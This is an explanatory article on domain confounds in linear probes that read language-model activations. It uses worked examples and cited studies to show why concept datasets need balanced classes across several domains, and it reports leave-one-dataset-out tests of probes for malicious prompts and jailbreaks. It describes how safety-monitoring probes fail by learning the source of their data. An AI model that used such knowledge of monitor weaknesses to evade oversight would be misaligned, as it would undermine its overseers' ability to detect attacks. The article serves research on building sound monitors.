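# Domain confounds in text probes: why concept datasets need several source domains

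## What is a domain confound in a text probe?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to detect a concept in text, such as deception or ambition. Its training requires a concept dataset, which consists of texts labelled for whether the concept is present. A domain confound is a statistical association in that dataset between the labels and the kind of text (its domain). If the association is strong, the probe can classify the texts correctly by domain, and its score then carries little information about the concept.

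Suppose a researcher wants a probe for urgency. She collects 1,000 "urgent" texts, all from hospital notes, and 1,000 "not urgent" texts, all from recipe blogs. She trains the probe on 80% of them and tests it on the rest, and it classifies nearly every text correctly. A probe that responded only to medical vocabulary would do just as well, because every medical text in her data is urgent and every recipe is not. Testing on 10,000 more texts from the same hospital and blogs would not reveal the problem. She could detect it with a hospital note such as "routine check-up, blood pressure normal, next appointment in March", which a medical-vocabulary probe would mark as urgent, or a recipe with the line "take the pan off the heat now, the oil is about to catch fire", which it would mark as not urgent.

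### Making a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta used in many probe studies, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

The researcher first picks a layer and a position. The last token is a common choice, since its activation can carry information from the whole text before it; some studies average over all tokens instead. She runs every labelled text through the model and stores h at that place, leaving the model itself unchanged. She then fits a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a threshold t, so that as far as possible

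w·h > t for texts with the concept, and w·h < t for texts without it.

Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, turns the score w·h into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h − t))), and finds the w and t that make the training labels most probable. To score a new text, she computes its h and then w·h. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a text lies along it.

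Fitting the probe uses only activations and labels, so the researcher's idea of urgency affects w only through her choice of texts. The fitted w is the direction that best separates those texts. If one class is hospital notes and the other is recipes, a "medical" direction separates them almost perfectly. The activations may well contain some information about urgency too, but using it would barely improve the separation.

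Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea back another year, to classifiers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Early probes mostly targeted properties such as part of speech or verb tense, while recent ones target more abstract concepts. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built datasets of roughly 8,000 to 15,000 examples each for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They trained probes on every layer of seven open models, using 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing at every stage except the first, where the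 last token's vector does not yet contain information about the preceding words. The researchers had a language model write the examples in pairs on shared sentence templates, so that a probe could not predict the label from a text's form. A researcher who joins two existing collections, as in the urgency example, does not have this safeguard.

### What a high score shows

People usually draw one of two conclusions from a high test score. One is that the model represents the concept. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and takes this kind of result to show that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers. Some people go further and take the size of the probe's output to measure how strongly the layer represents the concept,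 which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes as the usual interpretation.

The other conclusion is that a working probe can serve as a monitor. Once the model has computed its activations, a linear probe takes one multiplication per number in h, which is very little computation. Abdelwahab and colleagues propose running many such probes continuously while a model is in use.

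A probe's score by itself shows only that, in these data, a linear function of the activations can recover something that correlates with the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, writes that "probe accuracy is not diagnostic", since a classifier may exploit any feature that correlates with the labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can reach high performance by memorising individual words.

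Variables may also be easy to read out linearly from networks in general. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation that passed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights and then tried to recover them with a linear readout. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the readout worked about as well as on a network trained for the purpose. With enough varied features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. The experiments used synthetic data and images, so they don't measure how often this happens with text. But the same reasoning applies to any large, varied set of features, including the 4,096 numbers per token that a text probe reads.

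Even when a probe detects the intended concept, the model may not use it. A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if it affects what the model goes on to do. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that the probe is trained separately from the model, without reference to the model's own predictions. He describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that linear probes had found for properties such as part of speech, and found that removing a property the probes had detected accurately did not always greatly reduce the model's ability to predict words. Giulianelli and colleagues did find evidence of use when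 they adjusted activations with the help of a probe, which improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement on examples designed to test it. Whether a model uses a decodable concept seems to vary with the property and the model.

Because of the domain confound, the urgency probe has not shown that urgency is decodable, let alone that the model uses it. An intervention would not fix this and could mislead the researcher further. Deleting the "medical" direction might well change how the model handles hospital notes, and the researcher would then attribute the effect to urgency. The distinction between decodability and use matters less for a monitor, which only has to respond to the right texts. But those texts will come from many sources, so a monitor that has learned one hospital's vocabulary is of little use.

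### Shortcut learning

The general phenomenon is called shortcut learning, a name that has been standard since *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together many such failures. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the positions changed.

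Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector, which is a closer parallel to the urgency probe. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. They add that a larger dataset does not remove the opportunity for such shortcuts.

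Text classifiers had this problem before anyone built concept probes for large language models. For example, *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers meant to infer a writer's native language from English prose used mentions of Sweden as evidence that the author was Swedish.

### Four senses of "domain"

So far "domain" has loosely meant a kind of text, and the literature is not much more precise. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) calls the term overloaded and finds no common ground on what it covers. For probes, it helps to distinguish four senses: subject, genre or register, format, and source dataset. They differ in how well a text's vocabulary identifies them.

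A text's topic is easy to detect from its vocabulary. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) says that topic often shows in the distribution of words. For example, simple word counts would distinguish hospital notes from recipes.

Genre is the purpose and conventional style of a text, and register is its level of formality. Content words are a poor guide to either. To adapt an example from Saunders, a job advertisement and a product specification from the same company may both mention the company's name and its products, but they differ more in syntax, punctuation and sentence length. Genre also affects the small grammatical words that most people would think neutral. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) reports a test on a corpus that crossed six topics with six genres. An authorship classifier scored 94%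 when it was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and 82% when it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. In that corpus, a new genre lowered the score more than a new topic did.

People are not especially good at identifying genre either. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators assigned about 9,100 English sentences to 11 genres, with three annotators per sentence. The majority vote matched the true genre for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for sentences and 0.66 for passages. All three annotators labeled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from fiction. A researcher who reads through her texts and decides they all belong to one genre could easily be wrong.

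Format is the layout of a text, including lettered answer options, headings, chat turns and overall length. It can change independently of register, as Devbunova showed with a probe meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone barely changed the probe's output, but rewriting them as benchmark questions in a fixed template, such as multiple choice, made the probe classify most of them as tests. A list of content words would miss this change, although a count that includes option letters and field names would detect part of it.

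The source dataset is the existing collection from which a text comes. Many studies treat each source dataset as a domain, largely because the boundaries already exist. A collection usually has a typical subject, genre and format, and it also reflects how its compilers sampled and cleaned it. Two collections can therefore differ a good deal even when they look alike. Plank tested a part-of-speech tagger, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, on two samples of Twitter posts. It labelled 92% of the words correctly in one and 67% in the other. In the easier sample, 28% of the words were absent from the training data, compared with 52% in the harder one. Knowing that both samples came from Twitter would not have revealed this difference in vocabulary. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a setting in which a detector for malicious prompts can use the dataset as a shortcut, doing better by recognising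 which collection a prompt belongs to.

A shortcut can work even when the same words don't recur. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to restaurant and shop reviews that named the place of writing. The place was always a city in one-star reviews and always a country in five-star reviews, with a sliding mixture in between. They then fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller language model, to predict the rating, and tested it with cities and countries that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 65% when the pattern held and 38% when they reversed it. The model had learned the category, so the shortcut also worked with new names. Reversing the pattern lowers accuracy more than a neutral pattern would, so the drop is a high estimate of the shortcut's effect. The same experiment with formal and casual rewrites of the reviews gave 61% and 42%. These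 results come from training the whole model, not a probe on fixed activations. Still, if a language model's activations encode "medical" as a category, the urgency probe would also react to medical words that never occurred in its training set.

### Two routes to the shortcut

In the urgency example, the hospital texts are urgent and the recipe texts are not, so the domain predicts the label. The probe could score well by detecting the domain, even if the activations held no information about urgency. The pneumonia detector similarly used the source of its data to predict the label.

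Now suppose the researcher notices this, drops the recipes, and takes both her urgent and non-urgent texts from hospital notes. Recognising a hospital note no longer helps the probe tell them apart. But urgency in hospital notes has its own wording ("stat", "code blue", "crash team"), and the probe may learn that shortcut instead of anything more general. Strictly, this is not a domain confound, because the dataset has only one domain and so the label can't correlate with domain.

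Product reviews, where the concept is approval or disapproval, contain such domain-specific wording. Reviewers praise electronics as "compact" or "sharp", but are more likely to use "hooked" or "realistic" when praising video games, according to *Optimization Of Cross Domain Sentiment Analysis Using Sentiwordnet* (2014). Sometimes the same wording is positive in one domain and negative in another. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2013), "unpredictable" is good for a story but bad for a car's steering, and "go read the book" is praise in a book review but criticism in a film review.

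A probe that has learned to recognise hospital notes will label calm ones urgent. A probe that has learned the hospital's wording for urgency will classify those notes correctly but miss the urgency in the text about burning oil. If a word signals urgency in one domain and calm in another, this second probe may give the opposite of the correct answer. One dataset can produce both kinds of error, because if most of the urgent texts are hospital notes, most of the wording for urgency also comes from them.

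## Why does a concept dataset need several domains, and why is their number not enough?

A probe can fail by detecting the domain instead of the concept, as the urgency probe did, or by learning one domain's wording of the concept. Adding domains does little to fix the first problem. To stop a probe from using the domain, a researcher needs texts with and without the concept from every domain, in the same proportion in each. Using several such domains then reduces the influence of any one domain's wording. A simple model of activations explains why. Here, a domain is any group of texts whose activations share a component, whether from their subject, genre, format or source dataset.

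### A simple model of the confound

Assume that the activation of a text is the sum of three parts:

h = y·c + m_d + noise.

Here y is the label, 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The vector c is the concept direction, which the activation contains only when y is 1. The vector m_d is the signature of domain d, which is the same for every text in that domain. The noise covers all other differences between texts. It averages to zero and does not depend on the label or the domain.

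The simplest way to fit a probe is to average the activations of the positive texts (those with the concept) and subtract the average for the negative texts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this difference of means, on the grounds that it has more causal influence on a model's outputs than a direction fitted by logistic regression. In the additive model, it comes to

w = c + Σ_d [P(d|y=1) − P(d|y=0)]·m_d,

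where P(d|y=1) is the share of positive texts that come from domain d, and P(d|y=0) is the same share for negative texts. The sum over domains is the domain term. For the urgency dataset, w is c plus the hospital signature minus the recipe signature.

If each domain supplies the same share of the positives as of the negatives, every bracket is zero and w equals c. If the shares differ, the signatures might still cancel, but the researcher doesn't know them and can't count on this. The term vanishes for arbitrary signatures only if label and domain are independent. The domains can still differ in size, and the numbers of positives and negatives can be unequal. For example, a dataset in which 30% of the texts in every domain are positive meets this condition.

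Equal class sizes, however, don't constrain the brackets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear classifiers on equally many positive and negative examples, and they often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. *CG-Probes* (2026), which fits probes that grade patients' queries, describes how the domain term can arise when a researcher samples each grade independently: the grades may differ in topic, and the difference of means may then reflect the topic. It therefore pairs each query with a higher-grade variant on the same topic. Both queries have the same signature m_d, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

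### An example with numbers

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The concept adds 1 to the first, domain A adds 1.5 to the second, and domain B subtracts 1.5 from the second. So c = (1, 0), m_A = (0, 1.5) and m_B = (0, −1.5). Domain A supplies 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones. The brackets are then 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, the domain term is (0, 2.4), and

w = (1, 2.4).

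A typical negative text from A has the activation (0, 1.5) and scores 3.6. A typical positive text from B has the activation (1, −1.5) and scores −2.6, so the probe wrongly ranks the negative text above the positive one.

Some fitting methods, such as a linear discriminant, give less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each class. If the noise has variance 1, the first number has variance 1 within a class. The second has variance 1.81, because each class also mixes texts from A and B. The second weight therefore falls from 2.4 to 2.4/1.81, or about 1.33. The negative text from A now scores 2.0 and the positive text from B scores −1.0, so the negative text still ranks higher.

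The table gives the accuracy of both probes and of a probe that uses only c, assuming normally distributed noise, classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the class means.

| Direction | Positives from A, negatives from B | Positives from B, negatives from A | All texts, original 90/10 mixture | All texts, 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 2.4) | 94% | 12% | 86% | 53% |
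| Linear discriminant (1, 1.33) | 93% | 18% | 86% | 56% |
| Concept alone (1, 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

A researcher who tested all three on new texts with the original mixture would reject the only one that detects the concept. This can also happen with an imbalance smaller than 90/10. The difference of means gets the order wrong once A supplies more than about 56% of the positives and less than 44% of the negatives. The linear discriminant gets it wrong once A supplies more than two thirds of the positives and less than one third of the negatives.

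In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a second domain is added without balancing it. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, and then on the same data plus a second dataset. They divided the test images into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, and measured accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test images came from the same two sources. Both datasets contained sick and healthy patients, but in different proportions. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the two groups where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital would give the right answer, and fell in the other two, much like the second and third columns of the table.

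Compton and colleagues then removed healthy examples from the dataset with less disease until the rates matched. This improved accuracy for the worst group in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those did better than training on a single dataset. Balancing often lowered accuracy where adding the second dataset had originally helped, possibly because it discards data.

### Many domains with one class each

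Now suppose the researcher collects k domains for each class, 2k in all, but each domain still contains only one class. Let the signatures be independent random vectors of length s. Each contributes 1/k of its length to w, and they partly cancel because they point in different directions. The domain term then has a typical length of s·√(2/k), so halving it takes four times as many domains. If s is 1.5, the length is about 2.1 with one domain per class, 1.06 with four and 0.53 with 16.

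Adding domains does help, because with 16 per class the concept, which has length 1, outweighs the domain term. But the domain still predicts the label perfectly, both in the training data and in any test set from the same domains. A probe can use this because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a single direction can give every positive domain a high score and every negative domain a low one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the domain term alone could classify over 99% of the texts from all 32 domains correctly. A linear discriminant wouldn't reduce the domain term's weight, because all the domains in a class score about the same along this direction.

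A probe may therefore reach high accuracy on 32 domains and still have learned little about the concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends that researchers who combine datasets also report how accurately a probe can predict the source. If the probe predicts the source as accurately as the label, it may be detecting the source. This is a particular risk when a benchmark combines datasets that each contain a single class.

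It is also optimistic to assume that the signatures are independent. Suppose the urgent texts come from hospital notes, coastguard logs and fire-service reports, and the others come from recipes, travel blogs and poems. Professionals wrote all the urgent texts in a clipped style, so every positive signature contains the same extra vector g, and averaging k copies of g gives g. Adding police radio transcripts to the urgent class therefore wouldn't reduce g, but adding calm hospital notes and urgent travel blogs would.

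*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a shared component of this kind in the differences of means for six properties. It accounted for 68–97% of the variance in these differences, depending on the model. The paper interprets this component as a signal that someone had modified the prompt, regardless of which property was at issue. The weights of trained probes were much less alike, with an average cosine similarity below 0.06, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Training probably reduced the influence of the shared signal, which the difference of means had kept.

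### Why balance also needs several domains

When every domain contains both classes in the same proportion, the domain signatures cancel exactly, even with only one or two domains. But cues specific to one domain, such as "stat" for urgency in hospital notes, don't cancel, because they predict the label within that domain.

In the additive model, such a cue is an extra vector e_j that only the positive texts of domain j contain. With K equally large domains, it appears in 1/K of the positives, so

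w = c + (1/K)·(e_1 + … + e_K).

With K domains, each domain's cue gets 1/K of the weight it would have if that domain were the only one. This is the main reason to require several domains as well as balance.

Suppose each cue has length 2, the concept has length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. If the probe is trained only on hospital notes, an urgent note scores 5, with 1 from the concept and 4 from the cue. A calm note scores 0, so the threshold is halfway between, at 2.5. An urgent line in a recipe has no hospital wording, so it scores only 1 and the probe misses it. With ten balanced domains, an urgent training text scores 1.4 and the threshold is 0.7. An urgent text from an eleventh domain still scores 1, but the probe now detects it. In this example, the probe needs more than four training domains to detect urgency in a new one. That number grows with the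 square of the cue's length, so a cue twice as long would require more than 16.

A cue loses less weight when several domains share it. If half the domains mark urgency with exclamation marks, these keep half their weight. A cue that has opposite meanings in different domains can cancel out, as "unpredictable" would in a dataset with equal numbers of film and car reviews. A probe could still learn a list of all K cues, and this list would work well on the training domains. Adding domains makes each cue on the list less useful, while the concept helps with every text.

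### An experiment with adjustable correlation

For *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues created a dataset in which they could adjust the correlation between domain and another concept. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and labelled each one for domain (news, science, fantasy or other), sentiment, voice and tense. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is a positive science sentence in the active voice and present tense. The four labels were independent by default. To correlate science with positive sentiment, the researchers increased the share of sentences that had both, up to a correlation of 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so a probe that relied on it would score lower.

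The researchers trained logistic regression probes, with equal class sizes, on the middle layer of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's output correlated with the true label. The results were stable up to a training correlation of 0.5 and worsened beyond that. When they repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, the results dropped sharply from 0.9.

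Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which use no labels and re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. At correlations up to 0.9, most of them identified the concepts less well than the probes. One type, which learns from the differences between the activations of pairs of sentences, kept a stable score even at a correlation of 1. They conclude that with the best method, spurious correlations may not be a concern unless they are nearly complete.

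The additive model also predicts that moderate correlations do little harm to the linear discriminant if the noise is low. The correlation between label and domain is the difference in A's share between the two classes, so a 90/10 split is a correlation of 0.8. If the noise in the earlier two-number example is reduced to a standard deviation of 0.1, the linear discriminant gives the domain a weight below 0.01 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1 for the concept. The domain's weight is 0.06 at a correlation of 0.9, 0.54 at 0.99 and 3 at 1. When the concept is this easy to detect, a few texts that break the pattern are enough to show that the concept predicts the label better than the domain does, but at a correlation of 1 there are no such texts. The difference of means doesn't have this protection, because its weight for the domain is three times the correlation, however low the noise.

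Mueller and colleagues' experiment was close to the low-noise case. Their probes were nearly perfect on uncorrelated data, probably because the grammar expresses sentiment with a limited set of obvious words. Envy in real letters would be harder to detect, so a correlation of 0.5 could matter a lot there. When each domain in a dataset contains only one class, the correlation is 1, and at that level the probes did badly even on these easy sentences.

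Low noise doesn't guarantee that a probe uses only the concept's own features either. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider activations in which those features separate the classes perfectly. They prove that a classifier that maximises the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) will still give some weight to other features if they predict the label for the examples nearest the boundary. A small weight on these other features increases the margin by moving the boundary further from those examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough. The proof doesn't quantify the extra weight, so it is compatible with the small effects at moderate correlations.

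Removing the correlation can also make a large difference with real prompts. When Devbunova made format independent of the label in the training data, the probe marked 7.2% of reformatted user requests as test questions, down from 94.5%.

The researcher may still be unable to control the concept separately. Mueller and colleagues amplified the autoencoder feature most correlated with each concept and measured the effect on the other concepts. Amplifying one feature often changed several concepts at once, whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9.

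### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal without the additive model's strong assumptions about activations. Let Z be a property that should not affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. If Z is the domain in the additive model, this means w·m_d is the same for every domain.

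Nobody can observe the same text as both a hospital note and a recipe, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that a researcher can check in ordinary data. The consequences depend on how the labels arose. If the label came first, as when a researcher asks for a text that expresses envy, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If annotators labelled existing texts, and Z and the label are associated only through a common cause, the scores must be independent of Z across all texts. The two conditions are generally incompatible, but if label and domain are independent in the dataset, a predictor that meets the first also meets the second. An invariant predictor must meet the condition for its case, but meeting it does not prove that a predictor is invariant.

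They also ask when the best invariant predictor performs best in the worst case, if the association between Z and the label can change after training. One condition is overlap, which requires every value of Z that occurs with one label to occur with another label too. If Z is the domain, this rules out single-class domains. Overlap doesn't require equal proportions, but the condition applies to predictors that are already invariant, and a probe fitted in the usual way isn't constrained to be invariant.

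Their experiments used Amazon reviews, with the star rating as Z. They fine-tuned BERT to predict either whether the product was tagged "Clothing" or whether readers had found the review helpful. In training, the correlation between rating and label was −0.4. Accuracy fell steeply as they moved the correlation in the test data towards positive values, and at +0.6 the helpfulness predictions were worse than guessing. Adding a penalty for violating the appropriate independence condition made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

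A correlation of 0.4 therefore did substantial damage here, while a correlation of 0.5 did little damage to the probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Fine-tuning a whole model is different from fitting a probe, but the gap may also be partly due to task difficulty, since it is much harder to tell from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful than to tell the sentiment of a generated sentence.

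Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z as a domain label in general. If Z is a review's score and the domain is the website, a measure of review quality doesn't need to be invariant to the website, since changing the site might change the quality. Similarly, the urgency probe should give hospital notes higher scores on average if more of them are urgent, but it shouldn't score a calm hospital note higher than an equally calm recipe.

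### When the concept direction differs by domain

The additive model also assumes that c is the same in every domain. If each domain has its own direction c_d, a balanced dataset with K equal domains gives a probe along the average of these directions. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the probe separates the classes in each training domain by 1/√K of the distance that a probe for that domain alone would achieve, or a third of it with nine domains. In a new domain whose direction is at right angles to all of them, the probe does no better than guessing, even though the dataset is balanced, because the domains share no common direction.

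Something similar may happen with probes that detect whether a model answered a question correctly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on each of seven question datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with lower similarity tended to transfer worse. Activations clustered mainly by dataset and secondarily by correctness, which suggests that the domain signatures were also large. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes, as expected if the directions had little in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared correctness directions from three question datasets in five models and found no pair with a similarity above 0.31.

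Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that two probes can have low cosine similarity and still share a common direction. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including thousands along which activations hardly vary. When they weighted the dimensions by how much the activations varied, similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They largely failed on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On that task, they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

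A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, including sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a domain-general direction. It is weaker evidence than the transfer among the five kinds of truth, because a sum of separate directions can also work on every domain in the training set. But the two results together make it plausible that c_d has a part common to many domains and a part specific to each. The specific part would then get 1/K of its weight, like a local cue, while the common part would keep its full weight. The common part would be small in sycophantic lying, so a probe would need training examples of sycophantic lying however many other domains the dataset had.

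## How far do scores fall when a whole domain is held out?

A probe that relies on features specific to its training domains should do well on new texts from those domains and worse on texts from others. To measure the difference, researchers leave one domain out of the training data and test the probe on it. In this section, each source dataset counts as a domain unless stated otherwise. In one such test, the AUC of a probe for malicious prompts fell from 0.996 to 0.912. In another, the scores of probes for language proficiency fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Domain vocabulary probably accounts for part of these falls, but scores can also drop for other reasons, such as harder texts or different labellers.

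### The leave-one-domain-out test

For a dataset with K domains, the test has four steps:

1. Remove texts that occur in more than one domain.
2. Set one domain aside and fit the probe on the other K − 1. Choose the layer, the threshold and all other settings on those domains too.
3. Score the texts in the domain set aside, and record the AUC and the accuracy at the chosen threshold.
4. Put that domain back, set aside the next one, and continue until every domain has had its turn.

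Holding out each of K domains in turn gives K probes and K scores. The usual alternative is a random split, as in five-fold cross-validation, where the researcher shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. If 10,000 of the texts are emails from one company, then for every email in the test part, about 8,000 others from that company are in the training data, so anything the probe has learned about that company's emails will help. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the training data contains none of that company's emails when the probe is tested on them. The urgency dataset can't be tested this way, because without the hospital notes there are no urgent texts left to train on.

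The protocol comes from research on domain generalisation, which aims to train classifiers that work in unfamiliar domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) applied it to seven collections of images, holding out each domain in turn. The scores depended heavily on which domain they held out. In a collection with four styles of picture, classifiers trained on the other three styles scored 97.8% on photos but 78.0% on cartoons, so an average alone would be a poor guide to either score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warn against choosing settings by the score on the held-out domain, since that requires labels a researcher wouldn't have in practice.

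In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with natural domains such as hospitals, cameras and reviewers. They fixed the training and test domains for each dataset instead of rotating them. Performance fell substantially on all ten, but they had chosen the datasets for this and left out others where performance held up, including one on sentiment in Amazon reviews across product categories. So a new domain doesn't always cause a large fall, even where reviewers' wording differs.

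### Malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, applies the test to probes for malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email). The benign texts include company emails and ordinary questions. He merged one very small dataset into a related one, which left 17 to hold out. He then trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

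With the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99, so those scores did not show which would fall furthest. Fomin chose layers partly by held-out accuracy, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise against, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

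Six of the datasets came with official test sets. The table compares accuracy on these test sets when the training data included other texts from the same dataset with accuracy when it included no texts from that dataset. The two columns use different samples of texts, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Malicious texts | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
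|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only benign ones, so Fomin also calculated the gap on the mixed datasets alone, leaving out BIPIA, a prompt-injection dataset that is 95% malicious. On the remaining five, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. This appears to be a gap in accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC.

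The 12.5 points show that scores also fall on test sets with more than one class. The single-class datasets could still have contributed to that fall, because if they stayed in the training data, the probe could have learned from them to classify by source. The analysis also conflicts with Fomin's main results. He gives a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but his main results show a held-out accuracy of 63.1% on BIPIA, which allows a gap of at most 37. The two analyses must have differed in some way.

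Results on individual datasets were hard to predict. InjecAgent is a set of injections hidden in tool outputs. The probe detected 98.9% of its attacks using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none using activations from Qwen-3.5-2B. With Llama, the probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

A held-out dataset may also resemble one that remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so training on one could help the probe classify the other. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while accuracy on the other categories changed by less than four points. He also found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Both findings suggest that holding out single datasets was, if anything,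 too easy a test.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets, about 168,000 texts and five types of probe. All three work at Zenity and many of the datasets were the same, so this isn't an independent replication. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's AUC was 0.998 in cross-validation. With datasets held out, it averaged 0.814 over the seven that contained both classes, and the best of the five types averaged 0.918. More complex probes usually had a higher average AUC, but AUC depended more on which dataset was held out than on which probe was used.

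### Can a probe tell the datasets apart?

A probe can rely on a text's source only if the activations contain information about that source. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each text's dataset from the same layer-31 activations that the malicious-prompt probe used, and it was right for 89.1% of texts. Guessing randomly among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest about 14%.

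This shows only that the shortcut was available. To see whether the probe used it, Fomin identified the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets, and measured how much of the probe's weight vector lay along them. The share was 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. This overlap is far greater than chance would predict, although most of the weight vector lies elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the probe relied on the source, because some datasets may really be more malicious than others, which would also produce overlap. None of the seven standard corrections tried, most of them aimed at the dataset signal, closed the gap.

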